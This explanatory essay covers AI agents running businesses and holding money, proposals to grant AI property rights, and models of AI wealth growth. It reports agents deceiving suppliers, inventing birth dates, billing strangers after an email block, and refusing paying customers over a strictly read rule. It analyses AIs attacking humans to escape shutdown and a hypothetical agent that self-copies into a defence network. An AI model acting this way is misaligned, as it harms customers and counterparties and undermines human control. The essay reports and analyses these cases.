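In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna, which designed the shop and interviewed staff by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes many candles and four copies of a book about mushrooms. In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

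Andon Labs also put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent arranged electricity, outdoor seating permits and accounts with wholesalers, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An employee quoted in Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, explained that old orders dropped out of the text the model could process at one time, so it could no longer take them into account. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

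Another company, Bottleneck Labs, gave seven models a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could. The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. When email providers blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it used a payment service to send strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Harari and Milei had argued about what to do when an agent misbehaves without any human's instruction. The answer was simple in this case because Bottleneck Labs controlled the accounts and could stop the agent and void the invoices.

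In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mainly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but still came first, with an average loss of $89, because it did so little. It turned away paying customers because it interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly.

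Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes financial results for Andon Market from the news site SFGate.

| Trial | Starting money | Length | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | About 5 months | $60,000 left | Slashdot |
| Stockholm café | $21,000 | About 1 month | $5,700 in sales; over $16,000 spent | Landymore |
| Seven agents at Bottleneck Labs | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue; $360 spent, plus about $2,800 for the models | Bottleneck Labs |
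| Fifteen online businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | $826 in sales; $2,742 lost, before the cost of the models | Faisal |

The two short trials are weak evidence against the models, since few people could start a business and make a profit in three days. The shop and the café had more time, but they also had rent and wages to pay.

Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finishes with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers, for example by inventing past prices or keeping goods they had not paid for.

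The losses of 2026 are probably weak evidence about 2028, because models have improved quickly. When Andon Labs began building its first simulation in late 2024, models struggled to string several actions together. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit, as technews (2026) reports in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*. Andon Labs expects the shop and the café to become profitable too.

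### Truth Terminal's millions

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created and connected to an account on X, where it posts jokes and philosophy. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Arkham (2024). Other people created joke cryptocurrencies inspired by its posts, and its wallets received large donations of tokens, including Fartcoin.

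The bot could not spend any of this because it only generates text and cannot trade (IQ.wiki). Ayrey said that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity (quoted in IQ.wiki). He later sold most of the Fartcoin in a private deal, on condition that the buyer held it responsibly (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*). That left tokens worth over $7.4 million, which Ayrey could sell to cover the bot's running costs (Vasileva, *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*).

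If "most" means more than half, the whole Fartcoin holding was worth at least $15 million at that day's price. But Ayrey sold privately because an open sale might have crashed the market, so the wallet's contents could never have sold for their full value.

Ayrey also shapes what the bot publishes. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he chooses among the continuations the model writes. TBS Graduates' *Meet Truth Terminal* quotes him as saying that letting it post freely would be irresponsible, and that he helps it express harmful ideas more safely. He also says the model has persuaded him to act on its behalf. The model therefore has some influence over the money, but only through Ayrey, who can ignore it.

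The donors presumably wanted the bot to have the tokens, but a program cannot own anything. It would also have been hard for them to make Ayrey its trustee, because a private trust generally needs a beneficiary who can go to court. Until Ayrey transfers the wallet to a separate legal entity, a court would probably treat the tokens as his, and his creditors might be able to claim them.

Truth Terminal is unusual among crypto agents in having so much money. ASPERN counts nearly 1.7 million agents registered under one blockchain standard, but only 12% of the registrations include a readable description. When it tried to contact 2,040 machines that were supposed to host agents, 270 responded. It also found 2,266 pools of funds that are either declared to be run by software or hosted on a platform built for that purpose. Together they hold $927,400, an average of about $409 each, and ASPERN has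 identified 456 operators behind them. Another $4.5 billion is in pools that show signs of automated trading but have no such declaration. Automated trading is much older than AI agents, so this figure is poor evidence of agents with their own capital.

### What an agent needs to keep going

To keep running without a sponsor, an agent would need computing power, a way to hold money, enough income to cover its costs, and people or machines willing to do business with it.

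**Computing.** Every agent runs on hardware that belongs to somebody, usually a cloud company with a human or corporate customer. An agent built on Claude or GPT also depends on the model's developer, which can close the account. A model with downloadable weights avoids that dependence but still needs a machine. Xu proposes networks in which hardware owners would rent computing directly to agents for cryptocurrency. Secure chips could also hide an agent's private key from the machine's owner, who could then switch the agent off but not take its money. If the owner did switch it off and nobody else had the key, the money would be inaccessible.

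A wallet is the easiest requirement to meet, because any program can generate a key and receive cryptocurrency without permission, whereas a bank account needs a legal person behind it. In practice, as Xu acknowledges, a human intermediary still holds the legal identity, bank account or keys that an agent depends on. Even an agent that alone knew its key could lose the use of its USDC, a dollar-pegged token, because Circle, which issues it, can freeze the tokens at any address.

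An agent with savings *S*, monthly costs *C* and monthly revenue *R* can last *S*/(*C* − *R*) months, or indefinitely if *R* is at least *C*. Andon Market has been losing about $8,000 a month, so its remaining $60,000 would last until spring 2027, with around two years left on the lease. At Bottleneck Labs, running each agent's model cost about $400 over 72 hours. If the agents had paid this out of their $300 each, the average one would have run out of money after 54 hours.

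Unlike a human, an agent can save money by sleeping. Most of the agents at Bottleneck Labs were asleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours at a stretch. A sleeping agent uses almost no computing, so a small fund could keep it in existence for a long time, provided someone stored its files.

**Willing counterparties.** An AI agent can buy forecasts from a server through x402 without identifying itself, but a landlord, bank or employee will ask who is paying. In Andon Labs' newest trial, GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Some sign-up forms required a date of birth. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused because it would be "a false statement about identity", Faisal reports. An honest agent needs a human or a company to complete such a form.

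Agents still depend on a person or a company for most of these requirements, which makes them fairly easy to stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from open environments with no central authority. Andon Labs' shop and café are the first kind, since the company can overrule or replace either manager. An agent that buys from unknown sellers through x402 is already in an open environment, although its owner can still stop funding it.

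### How close this comes to corporate ownership

An archived page from Andon Market's website advertised the shop as "AI-owned" and printed a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna's own post, *On Running a Real Business*, is more accurate and credits Andon Labs with providing the lease and the employees. Luna has no legal claim to the shop's money. If Andon Labs closed the shop, Luna could not sue, and unless the shop has its own company, Andon Labs' creditors could claim the $60,000.

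The *peculium* of Roman law is a closer precedent than the corporation. It was a fund that a slave could trade with, sometimes running a substantial business, but the master owned it and could take it back. Luna probably has less freedom than many such slaves did. According to Slashdot, one of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

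An agent would come closer to owning capital if it alone held its key and paid for its own computing out of what it earned. Its funds would be hard for anyone's creditors to reach, like the money inside a DAO's program. But it would still have no right that a court would enforce against anyone who took the money, whereas even an infant heir has one.

A company can already provide the legal rights that an AI agent lacks. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the software it uses in its own trials. Pion lets an agent run a business with access to the business's email, phone and bank account. An ordinary company, with perpetual succession and protection from its shareholders' creditors, then legally owns the money, and the agent takes the place of the company's managers.

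## Proposals to give AI agents property rights, and laws that forbid it

Today, an AI agent that runs a company manages someone else's money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that highly capable AI systems should own money themselves because this would make humans safer. A related proposal, the A-corp, would let AI systems run a company that humans own. Critics think AI should never be a legal person, and at least three American states have passed laws that forbid it.

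### Why each side would attack first

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans, can plan around what humans are likely to do, and have goals that differ somewhat from their owners'. The law treats such a system as the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would help. The AI could not pursue its goals after that, so it has a reason to act before the company does.

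They model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
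| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000.

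Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner takes what the loser would have used, that attacking is better than being caught off guard, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game of this kind to escape, and they accept that other games might fit. In an *assurance game*, for example, each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. The model therefore describes what would happen if the conflict took this form, but is not evidence that the conflict will.

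### Why promises are not enough

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because an AI victory would leave no human court to hear the case and a human attack would destroy the AI with the claim. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down, because it would have nothing more to lose.

Humans could instead promise not to delete AIs or change their goals, while still making them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the payoff for humans who exploit it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking (1,000), and humans still do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone (3,000).

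This peace is fragile because the promise has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AIs and still leave humans with more than 3,000. It can therefore work only if an unopposed attack was worth more than 4,000 to begin with.

AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give something up every day. This doubt would grow if AIs were becoming more powerful, because humans might prefer to attack while they could still win. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

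### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts that courts will enforce. For this to be worth anything, an AI must also be able to own property, so that it can keep what it earns. It must also be able to bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm), so that nobody can dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all three rights.

AIs need computing power, and humans own the computers. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Without courts, each side would be tempted to take what the other delivered and give nothing back. In the model, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0, so neither side delivers and each gets 1. If courts make the cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, less than the 3 each side gets from an honest trade.

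Each trade earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| AIs keep trading | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks, since 1,000 is better than nothing. This makes the new game an assurance game, in which each side needs some reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want lawmakers to grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit AIs without much risk. Humans would lose a lot by giving up that advantage, so doing it would be a believable sign that they intended to trade.

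The argument draws on research on human conflict. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The English East India Company is a less encouraging precedent, since it conquered Bengal despite about a century of trade there. In the model, an attack ends all trade, but the weavers in Bengal kept working, so the company got the benefits of conquest without losing the goods. AIs that still needed human labour after winning a war might also be able to compel it.

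### How much the future has to matter

The argument also requires both sides to care about distant gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency of people to value a gain less the longer they must wait for it. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed.

That is true only for very patient traders. Suppose an AI values each trade at a fraction *d* of the one before it. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is then worth

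3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994, so the value of a trade must fall by less than 0.06% with each round of waiting. An AI that trades once a day could discount next year's gains by almost 20% and still prefer peace. If it made trades of the same size once a month, it could discount them by only about 0.7%. A less patient AI trading monthly would not prefer peace, however many trades it expected to make.

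The risk that trade will stop reduces the value of future trade to an AI, just as impatience does. An AI that trades daily and expects its developer to replace it in about a year would gain roughly 1,095 units from trade, far less than it could gain from an attack. Tort rights would help by making it unlawful to destroy the AI, but only if the AI expected those rights to last.

The model also gives a side that attacks after 1,000 trades a total of 5,000, as if it had to give back the 3,000 it had already earned. A real attacker would keep those earnings, and would have more to seize because trade had made the other side richer. Peace therefore depends on how many trades each side still expects, and 1,667 successful trades in the past would not make it secure.

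### A balance of power that might not last

Granting rights would make little difference to AIs that humans can reliably control, or to AIs that could overpower humanity with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein focus on the AIs in between, for which war is possible but risky. In their example, war destroys 20% of the world's resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%. Each side can therefore expect 40% on average from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more.

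By the same arithmetic, if the AIs would win nine times out of ten, they could expect 72% of the resources from a war, and humans could expect 8%. Peace would still be possible, but the AIs would insist on at least 72%, leaving humans with between 8% and 28%. The model is about avoiding war, and a peace that satisfies it could still leave humans with little of the world's property.

Property rights could upset the balance, because an AI could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights might only delay a war until humans could no longer win it. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. It would have no right to copy itself freely and no general right to privacy.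 Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

They also suggest making sure the AIs would lose more if they attacked, for example with a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Humans could manage without those chips much better than AIs could.

Much of the proposal's safety depends on regulators enforcing the duties against AIs that are already hard to control. Lawmakers would have to grant the rights before AIs became dangerous, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it will be hard to tell when that is about to happen. They would rather act too early than too late, because they think humans could still control weaker AIs that had rights. This assumes that humans would be willing to take the rights back after AIs had become part of the economy. Salib and Goldstein expect that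 a frightening attack would persuade people to do so, but an AI slowly gaining power within the law might never attack.

### When humans have little to sell

AIs that were better than humans at every kind of work might still hire humans. Salib and Goldstein compare such AIs to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its computers and save the chips for work it values more.

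This works only if AIs are short of something humans don't need. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. If AIs were short of electricity, Salib and Goldstein write, they would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

Even if AIs hire people, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. Suppose an AI-controlled robot needs five hours of a chip's time to make a repair, and an hour of that time is worth $2. Leaving aside the cost of the robot, the AI will pay a person at most $10 for the repair, however long it takes them. If the chip's time were worth $200 an hour, the maximum would be $1,000. Salib and Goldstein think humans could become immensely wealthy by trading with AIs, but do not claim they will. That outcome would depend heavily on computing power staying scarce.

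Humans could also sell AIs land, energy and computers. These sales would give AIs a reason to keep the peace only until they had bought what they wanted, and most of the money would go to the people who already owned those assets.

### A company that humans own and AIs run

Somebody has to be able to identify an AI before it can own property or honour a contract. Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, describe a householder who asks an AI agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the programs no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

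One proposal is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which would be a legal person like any other company. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and a change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded.

AI systems would run the company using a secret digital key, which the owner would first give to an AI manager. The manager could issue more limited *tokens* to other AIs, such as one to inspect the router's settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or seller would check that a token was valid and covered the transaction, and would not need to know which AI copy was using it.

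Every signed action would therefore be traceable to a company, and through it to its human owners. The company could not argue in its defence that a subordinate AI had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the subordinate as a separate agent. Owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could hold them personally liable if they had used the company for fraud or given it too little money. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register voluntarily, so they propose requiring AI agents to belong to an A-corp before taking economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to check that they do.

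The A-corp gives AIs less than Salib and Goldstein's proposal does, because the human shareholders are still the residual claimants. They could pay themselves all the company's money and close it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owners of a successful A-corp might let its AI managers spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But an AI whose income depends on an owner's goodwill has less reason to avoid conflict with humans than one that owns what it earns.

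### Telling copies apart

Connecting an action to a human owner is not enough if the owner could not have prevented it, so Arbel and colleagues also want penalties to influence the AIs themselves. This requires the law to identify a group of AIs that act together towards the same goals. Unlike a human, who has one body, an AI agent may be a changing collection of copies and models that appear and vanish within minutes.

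Arbel and colleagues expect money to solve this problem without anyone having to decide which copies count as the same agent. An AI needs computing power to do anything, and the A-corp pays for it, so an AI manager risks its own goals whenever it shares control. If its task is to book a flight to Istanbul, it would be foolish to give full control to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, though it might let that copy find a taxi to the airport. Companies whose managers share control carelessly would waste their money and fail. Most surviving companies would have leading AIs with the same goals, so a fine on the company would set back those goals.

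Each new copy would also need some of the company's money to run. An AI that secretly copied itself to another server would have no funds there. In the article's comparison, the copy would be like DNA in a test tube until somebody paid to run it.

Competition of this kind removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm. An A-corp whose AIs all agreed on a profitable fraud would survive until someone discovered the fraud. The AI supervisor at Anthropic's office shop was lenient, which suggests that current agents may also find it difficult to delegate carefully.

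### Would A-corps speed up human disempowerment?

One objection to A-corps is that successful ones would accumulate wealth until AIs controlled much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that they expect AI to take over a large part of the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the profits may go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let a company grow only if it had a good record.

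This addresses worries about inequality better than worries about control. An A-corp takes no power away from a legislature, and a public register would make it easier to tax. But an A-corp's human owners would receive its profits and could vote and lobby against the taxes. They might defend the company's independence as long as it paid them well, even if they had little say in what it did.

### The case against AI persons

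*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) sets out the case against AI personhood. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, and quotes Harari's fear that companies without humans could become "the most successful corporations in the world" and could lobby politicians and sue people.

Some campaigners want rights for AI on moral grounds. The Sentience Institute argues that legal personhood would help protect AI systems that could suffer, and the United Foundation for AI Rights compares bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote. Brakel objects that such comparisons present "corporate risk management as civil rights advocacy". Salib and Goldstein avoid the dispute, since their model depends only on how AIs behave. They think too little is known about consciousness to base legal rights on it. They add that if AIs did matter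 morally, contract and property rights would also help the AIs by letting them pursue what they valued.

**Liability.** Brakel warns that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks the company would not take itself, then let the entity fail. Chesterman raises a similar objection to legal personality for AI. Arbel and colleagues answer that anyone who negligently built or deliberately misused a harmful AI would still be liable, and that courts could pursue the owners of an A-corp that had too little money to pay damages. Victims of an A-corp would then be no better or worse off than victims of an ordinary limited company.

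Compulsory insurance would protect victims more reliably. Chesterman recommends that the law require financial security against potential harm. He also accepts that states could create corporate structures for AI if they proved necessary, as long as any limits on liability were transparent. The A-corp could meet those conditions, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

One AI could be copied thousands of times overnight, with every copy sharing the same interests, and Brakel points out that "one person, one vote" assumes nobody can mass-produce voters. AIs with a right to free speech could flood public debate, and AIs able to sue might challenge even a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content.

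Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely, and they take no firm position on political rights. They note that foreign companies and non-citizens can enforce contracts in American courts but cannot vote in federal elections. The same arrangement could keep AIs from voting, but Salib and Goldstein would still let them sue, and even a limited number of AIs could file lawsuits far faster than people can.

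Property rights may also be hard to grant without speech rights following. American corporations won speech rights in court long after they could own property, although Brakel says that corporations' legal status stops well short of free speech. Brakel's case is therefore stronger than the article makes it.

**Punishment.** Brakel doubts that taking an AI's money is like fining a person, or that threatening to switch it off is like threatening a person with prison. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI can be deterred without feeling fear, because an AI that pursues goals and needs money to achieve them will tend to avoid actions that could cost it money.

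That argument is persuasive for an agent with long-term plans, but less so for one that will finish its task in an hour. If the task is to book a flight, a judgment two years later cannot undo the booking. The A-corp is meant to solve this by giving the court a lasting company to fine, but the fine will deter short-lived agents only if a manager with longer plans controls what they do.

Chesterman also thinks AI can take part in business without the law creating a new kind of legal person. American law already lets software make contracts and attributes them to whoever is using the software, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. Salib and Goldstein believe this approach will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. For now Chesterman is right, because nearly all AI agents still depend on a person or company.

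### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. The most advanced ones might become "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. This was one option in the resolution, which also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

The European Commission never proposed giving AI systems legal personality. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the next year an expert group appointed by the Commission advised that it was unnecessary. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The European Union has instead imposed duties on the companies that make and use AI. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product, so people injured by it can claim against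 the manufacturer. The rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### American bans on AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI personhood.

| State | Year | What the law does | What it covers besides AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars the grant of personhood | Environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person | Environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects |
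| Utah | 2024 | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood | A longer list, including land, bodies of water, plants and animals |

These lists suggest that legislators were thinking about rivers and animals at least as much as about software. The laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal, under which an AI would hold rights in its own name, but they do not appear to apply to companies that AI systems run. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations, and a company can follow an AI's decisions without making the AI a person. An A-corp or a zero-member company would therefore probably be legal under all three laws, if the state's company law otherwise allowed it.

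A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes much further: it would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to own property or serve as a company's director, officer or manager. Legislators in Missouri introduced a similar bill the same year. A law like this would prohibit the A-corp, which depends on an AI manager, but it would be harder to apply to a company whose human manager approved whatever an AI recommended.

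Public opinion favors the bans. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters by the news service The Center Square and the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights. In it, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Given that margin, few politicians are likely to propose property rights for AI soon. The poll is less useful for predicting what voters would think of A-corps, because someone who sees AI as a tool might be happy to own a company that it runs.

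## How fast AI owners could outgrow human ones

Suppose some AI systems owned capital, either because the law let them or because they ran companies with no human members. Their share of the world's wealth would depend mainly on how much faster their wealth grew than everyone else's. Even a small advantage in growth would greatly increase that share if it lasted for a century, but few business advantages last that long.

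### A model with two owners

If an owner lives entirely on capital, earns a return of *r* a year and saves a fraction *s* of it, the capital grows at a rate of *sr*. A person who earns 6% and spends half of the income gets 3% richer each year. An AI owner that earned the same 6% and spent only a tenth of the income, on computing, would get 5.4% richer.

If AI capital *A* grows at a rate *a* and human capital *H* grows at a rate *h*, then after *t* years

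*A*/*H* = (*A*₀/*H*₀) × e^((*a* − *h*)*t*)

The ratio of AI-owned to human-owned capital changes at a rate that depends only on the difference between the two growth rates. If AI owners start with 1% of all capital, the ratio starts at 1/99. They own half when it reaches 1, and the time this takes is ln 99 (about 4.6) divided by the difference in growth rates.

| AI owners' growth advantage | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
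| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 5 percentage points | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 20 percentage points | 12 | 23 | 34 |

If AI owners' capital grew 5 percentage points a year faster than human owners' capital, AI owners would take half a century to own a tenth of the world's capital and only another 44 years to own half.

AI owners' starting share matters less than one might expect. The agent-run funds that ASPERN counted held $927,400, or about two billionths of the world's wealth if that is very roughly $500 trillion. From that share, a 20-point advantage in annual growth would bring AI owners to half of the world's wealth in about a century, and a 5-point advantage would do so in about 400 years.

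### Where an advantage could come from, and what would wear it down

AI owners would not need food, housing or holidays. But if they earn the same return as humans, thrift alone cannot make their wealth grow faster by more than that return. At a 6% return, the wealth of an AI owner that spent nothing would grow 5 percentage points faster than that of humans only if the humans spent five sixths of their investment income. A 20-point advantage would require much better investments than humans have, or much higher returns for everyone.

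Having no heirs would help AI owners less. When heirs split up a family's fortune, humans still own all of it, so the human share of capital falls only if the heirs spend more than their parents did.

By investing better, AI owners could earn much higher returns than human owners for a while. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) draws on research showing that returns already vary among human households, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. In its model, 92% of a household's advantage carries over to the next year, so half of it disappears in about eight years. If AI owners began with a 5-point lead that faded at this rate, their share of capital would rise from 1% to just under 2% and stay there.

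An agent that found a profitable business could cheaply open a thousand like it within days, which might make AI owners' lead last longer. But competitors could copy the idea just as quickly, and the thousandth business would attract fewer customers than the first. Humans could also hire the same AI models to invest for them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that equally good AI advisers would give everyone the same return, which would freeze each person's share of wealth. Equal returns would remove the advantage of investing better, but some owners' wealth would still grow faster if they spent less than others.

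Costs can remove most of an advantage. Suppose AI owners earn 15% a year before costs, while human capital grows at 3%. Computing takes 3 points, leaving 12%, and tax takes a quarter of that, leaving 9%. Theft and business failure cost AI owners another 4% of their capital each year, so it grows at 5%. Their advantage over human owners falls from 12 points to 2, and the time they need to go from 1% of all capital to half rises from 38 years to 230. Thellusson's trustees, who were supposed to save all the income, did worse than this.

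### Pasinetti and the importance of wages

The model with two owners leaves out wages, which let people with no capital start acquiring some. The economist Luigi Pasinetti included wages in a model with two classes. Capitalists live on profits alone and save a fraction *s*<sub>c</sub> of them. Workers save a smaller fraction *s*<sub>w</sub> of both their wages and the profits on their past savings.

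Pasinetti (1962), in *Rate of Profit and Income Distribution*, showed that if the economy grows at a steady rate *n*, the rate of profit *r* must be *n*/*s*<sub>c</sub>, where *s*<sub>c</sub> is the share of their income that capitalists save. Capitalists' wealth grows at *s*<sub>c</sub>*r*, and in a steady state it must grow as fast as the economy. Many economists found it strange that workers' saving has no effect on this steady-state rate of profit. *Pasinetti Paradox*, an encyclopedia article by Thomas Michl, explains that extra saving by workers lowers the rate for a time, but this also cuts capitalists' income. Workers then own more of the capital, and the rate of profit recovers.

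Pasinetti's model also shows how much capital each class ends up with. *A Two-class Economy from the Multi-sectoral Perspective* (Kurose, 2020) sets out a version in which workers' profits equal their wages multiplied by *s*<sub>w</sub>/(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>w</sub>), where *s*<sub>w</sub> and *s*<sub>c</sub> are the shares of income that workers and capitalists save. If AI owners replace the capitalists and save everything, people save 10% of their income, and wages are 70% of national income, then people receive profits worth 0.1/0.9 × 70, or about 8% of national income. Total profits are 30% of national income, so people keep about a quarter of the capital indefinitely, even though the AI owners never spend anything.

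If wages fell to 10% of national income, then by the same formula, people would end up with about 1% of the capital. The share held by people who lived on investments alone would shrink towards zero unless they saved as much as the AI owners did.

Pasinetti's result fails when workers' saving rate is higher than capitalists' saving rate multiplied by the share of profits in national income. Workers' wealth then grows faster than capitalists' until the capitalists own almost nothing, as Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1966. With the figures above, people would have to save more than 30% of their income to overtake AI owners who saved everything.

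It also fails in the opposite direction if machines can easily replace workers. Zamparelli, in *Wealth Distribution, Elasticity of Substitution and Piketty*, finds that when the economy can keep growing just by adding capital, the thriftier capitalists' share of wealth approaches 100%. This case is the most relevant to advanced AI, which is largely meant to do what workers do. He also finds that a tax on capital income shifts wealth back to workers. Mattauch, Klenert and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming wealth inequality by capital taxes that finance public investment*, find that at high tax rates, families that save for all future generations even disappear from the model. An AI owner that never died would save in much the same way.

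### Do smarter investors end up with everything?

Many economists have argued that markets gradually move money from investors with wrong beliefs to investors with accurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006) proved a version of this in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* Their related paper *The Market Organism* (2006) gives each investor a survival index, which is the logarithm of the investor's patience minus a measure of how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. In the long run, any investor whose index is below the highest ends up with almost nothing to spend.

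Suppose six years in ten are wet, and investors bet on the weather. An AI owner knows the odds and puts 60% of its money on a wet year and 40% on a dry one. A human investor thinks the odds are even and puts 50% on each. If both reinvest the same fraction of their wealth, the AI owner's wealth relative to the human's rises by 20% after a wet year and falls by 20% after a dry one. On average, the AI owner's wealth grows only 2 percentage points a year faster. If the AI owner reinvests 95% of its wealth each year and the human reinvests 98%, the human slowly becomes the richer of the two, despite misjudging the odds.

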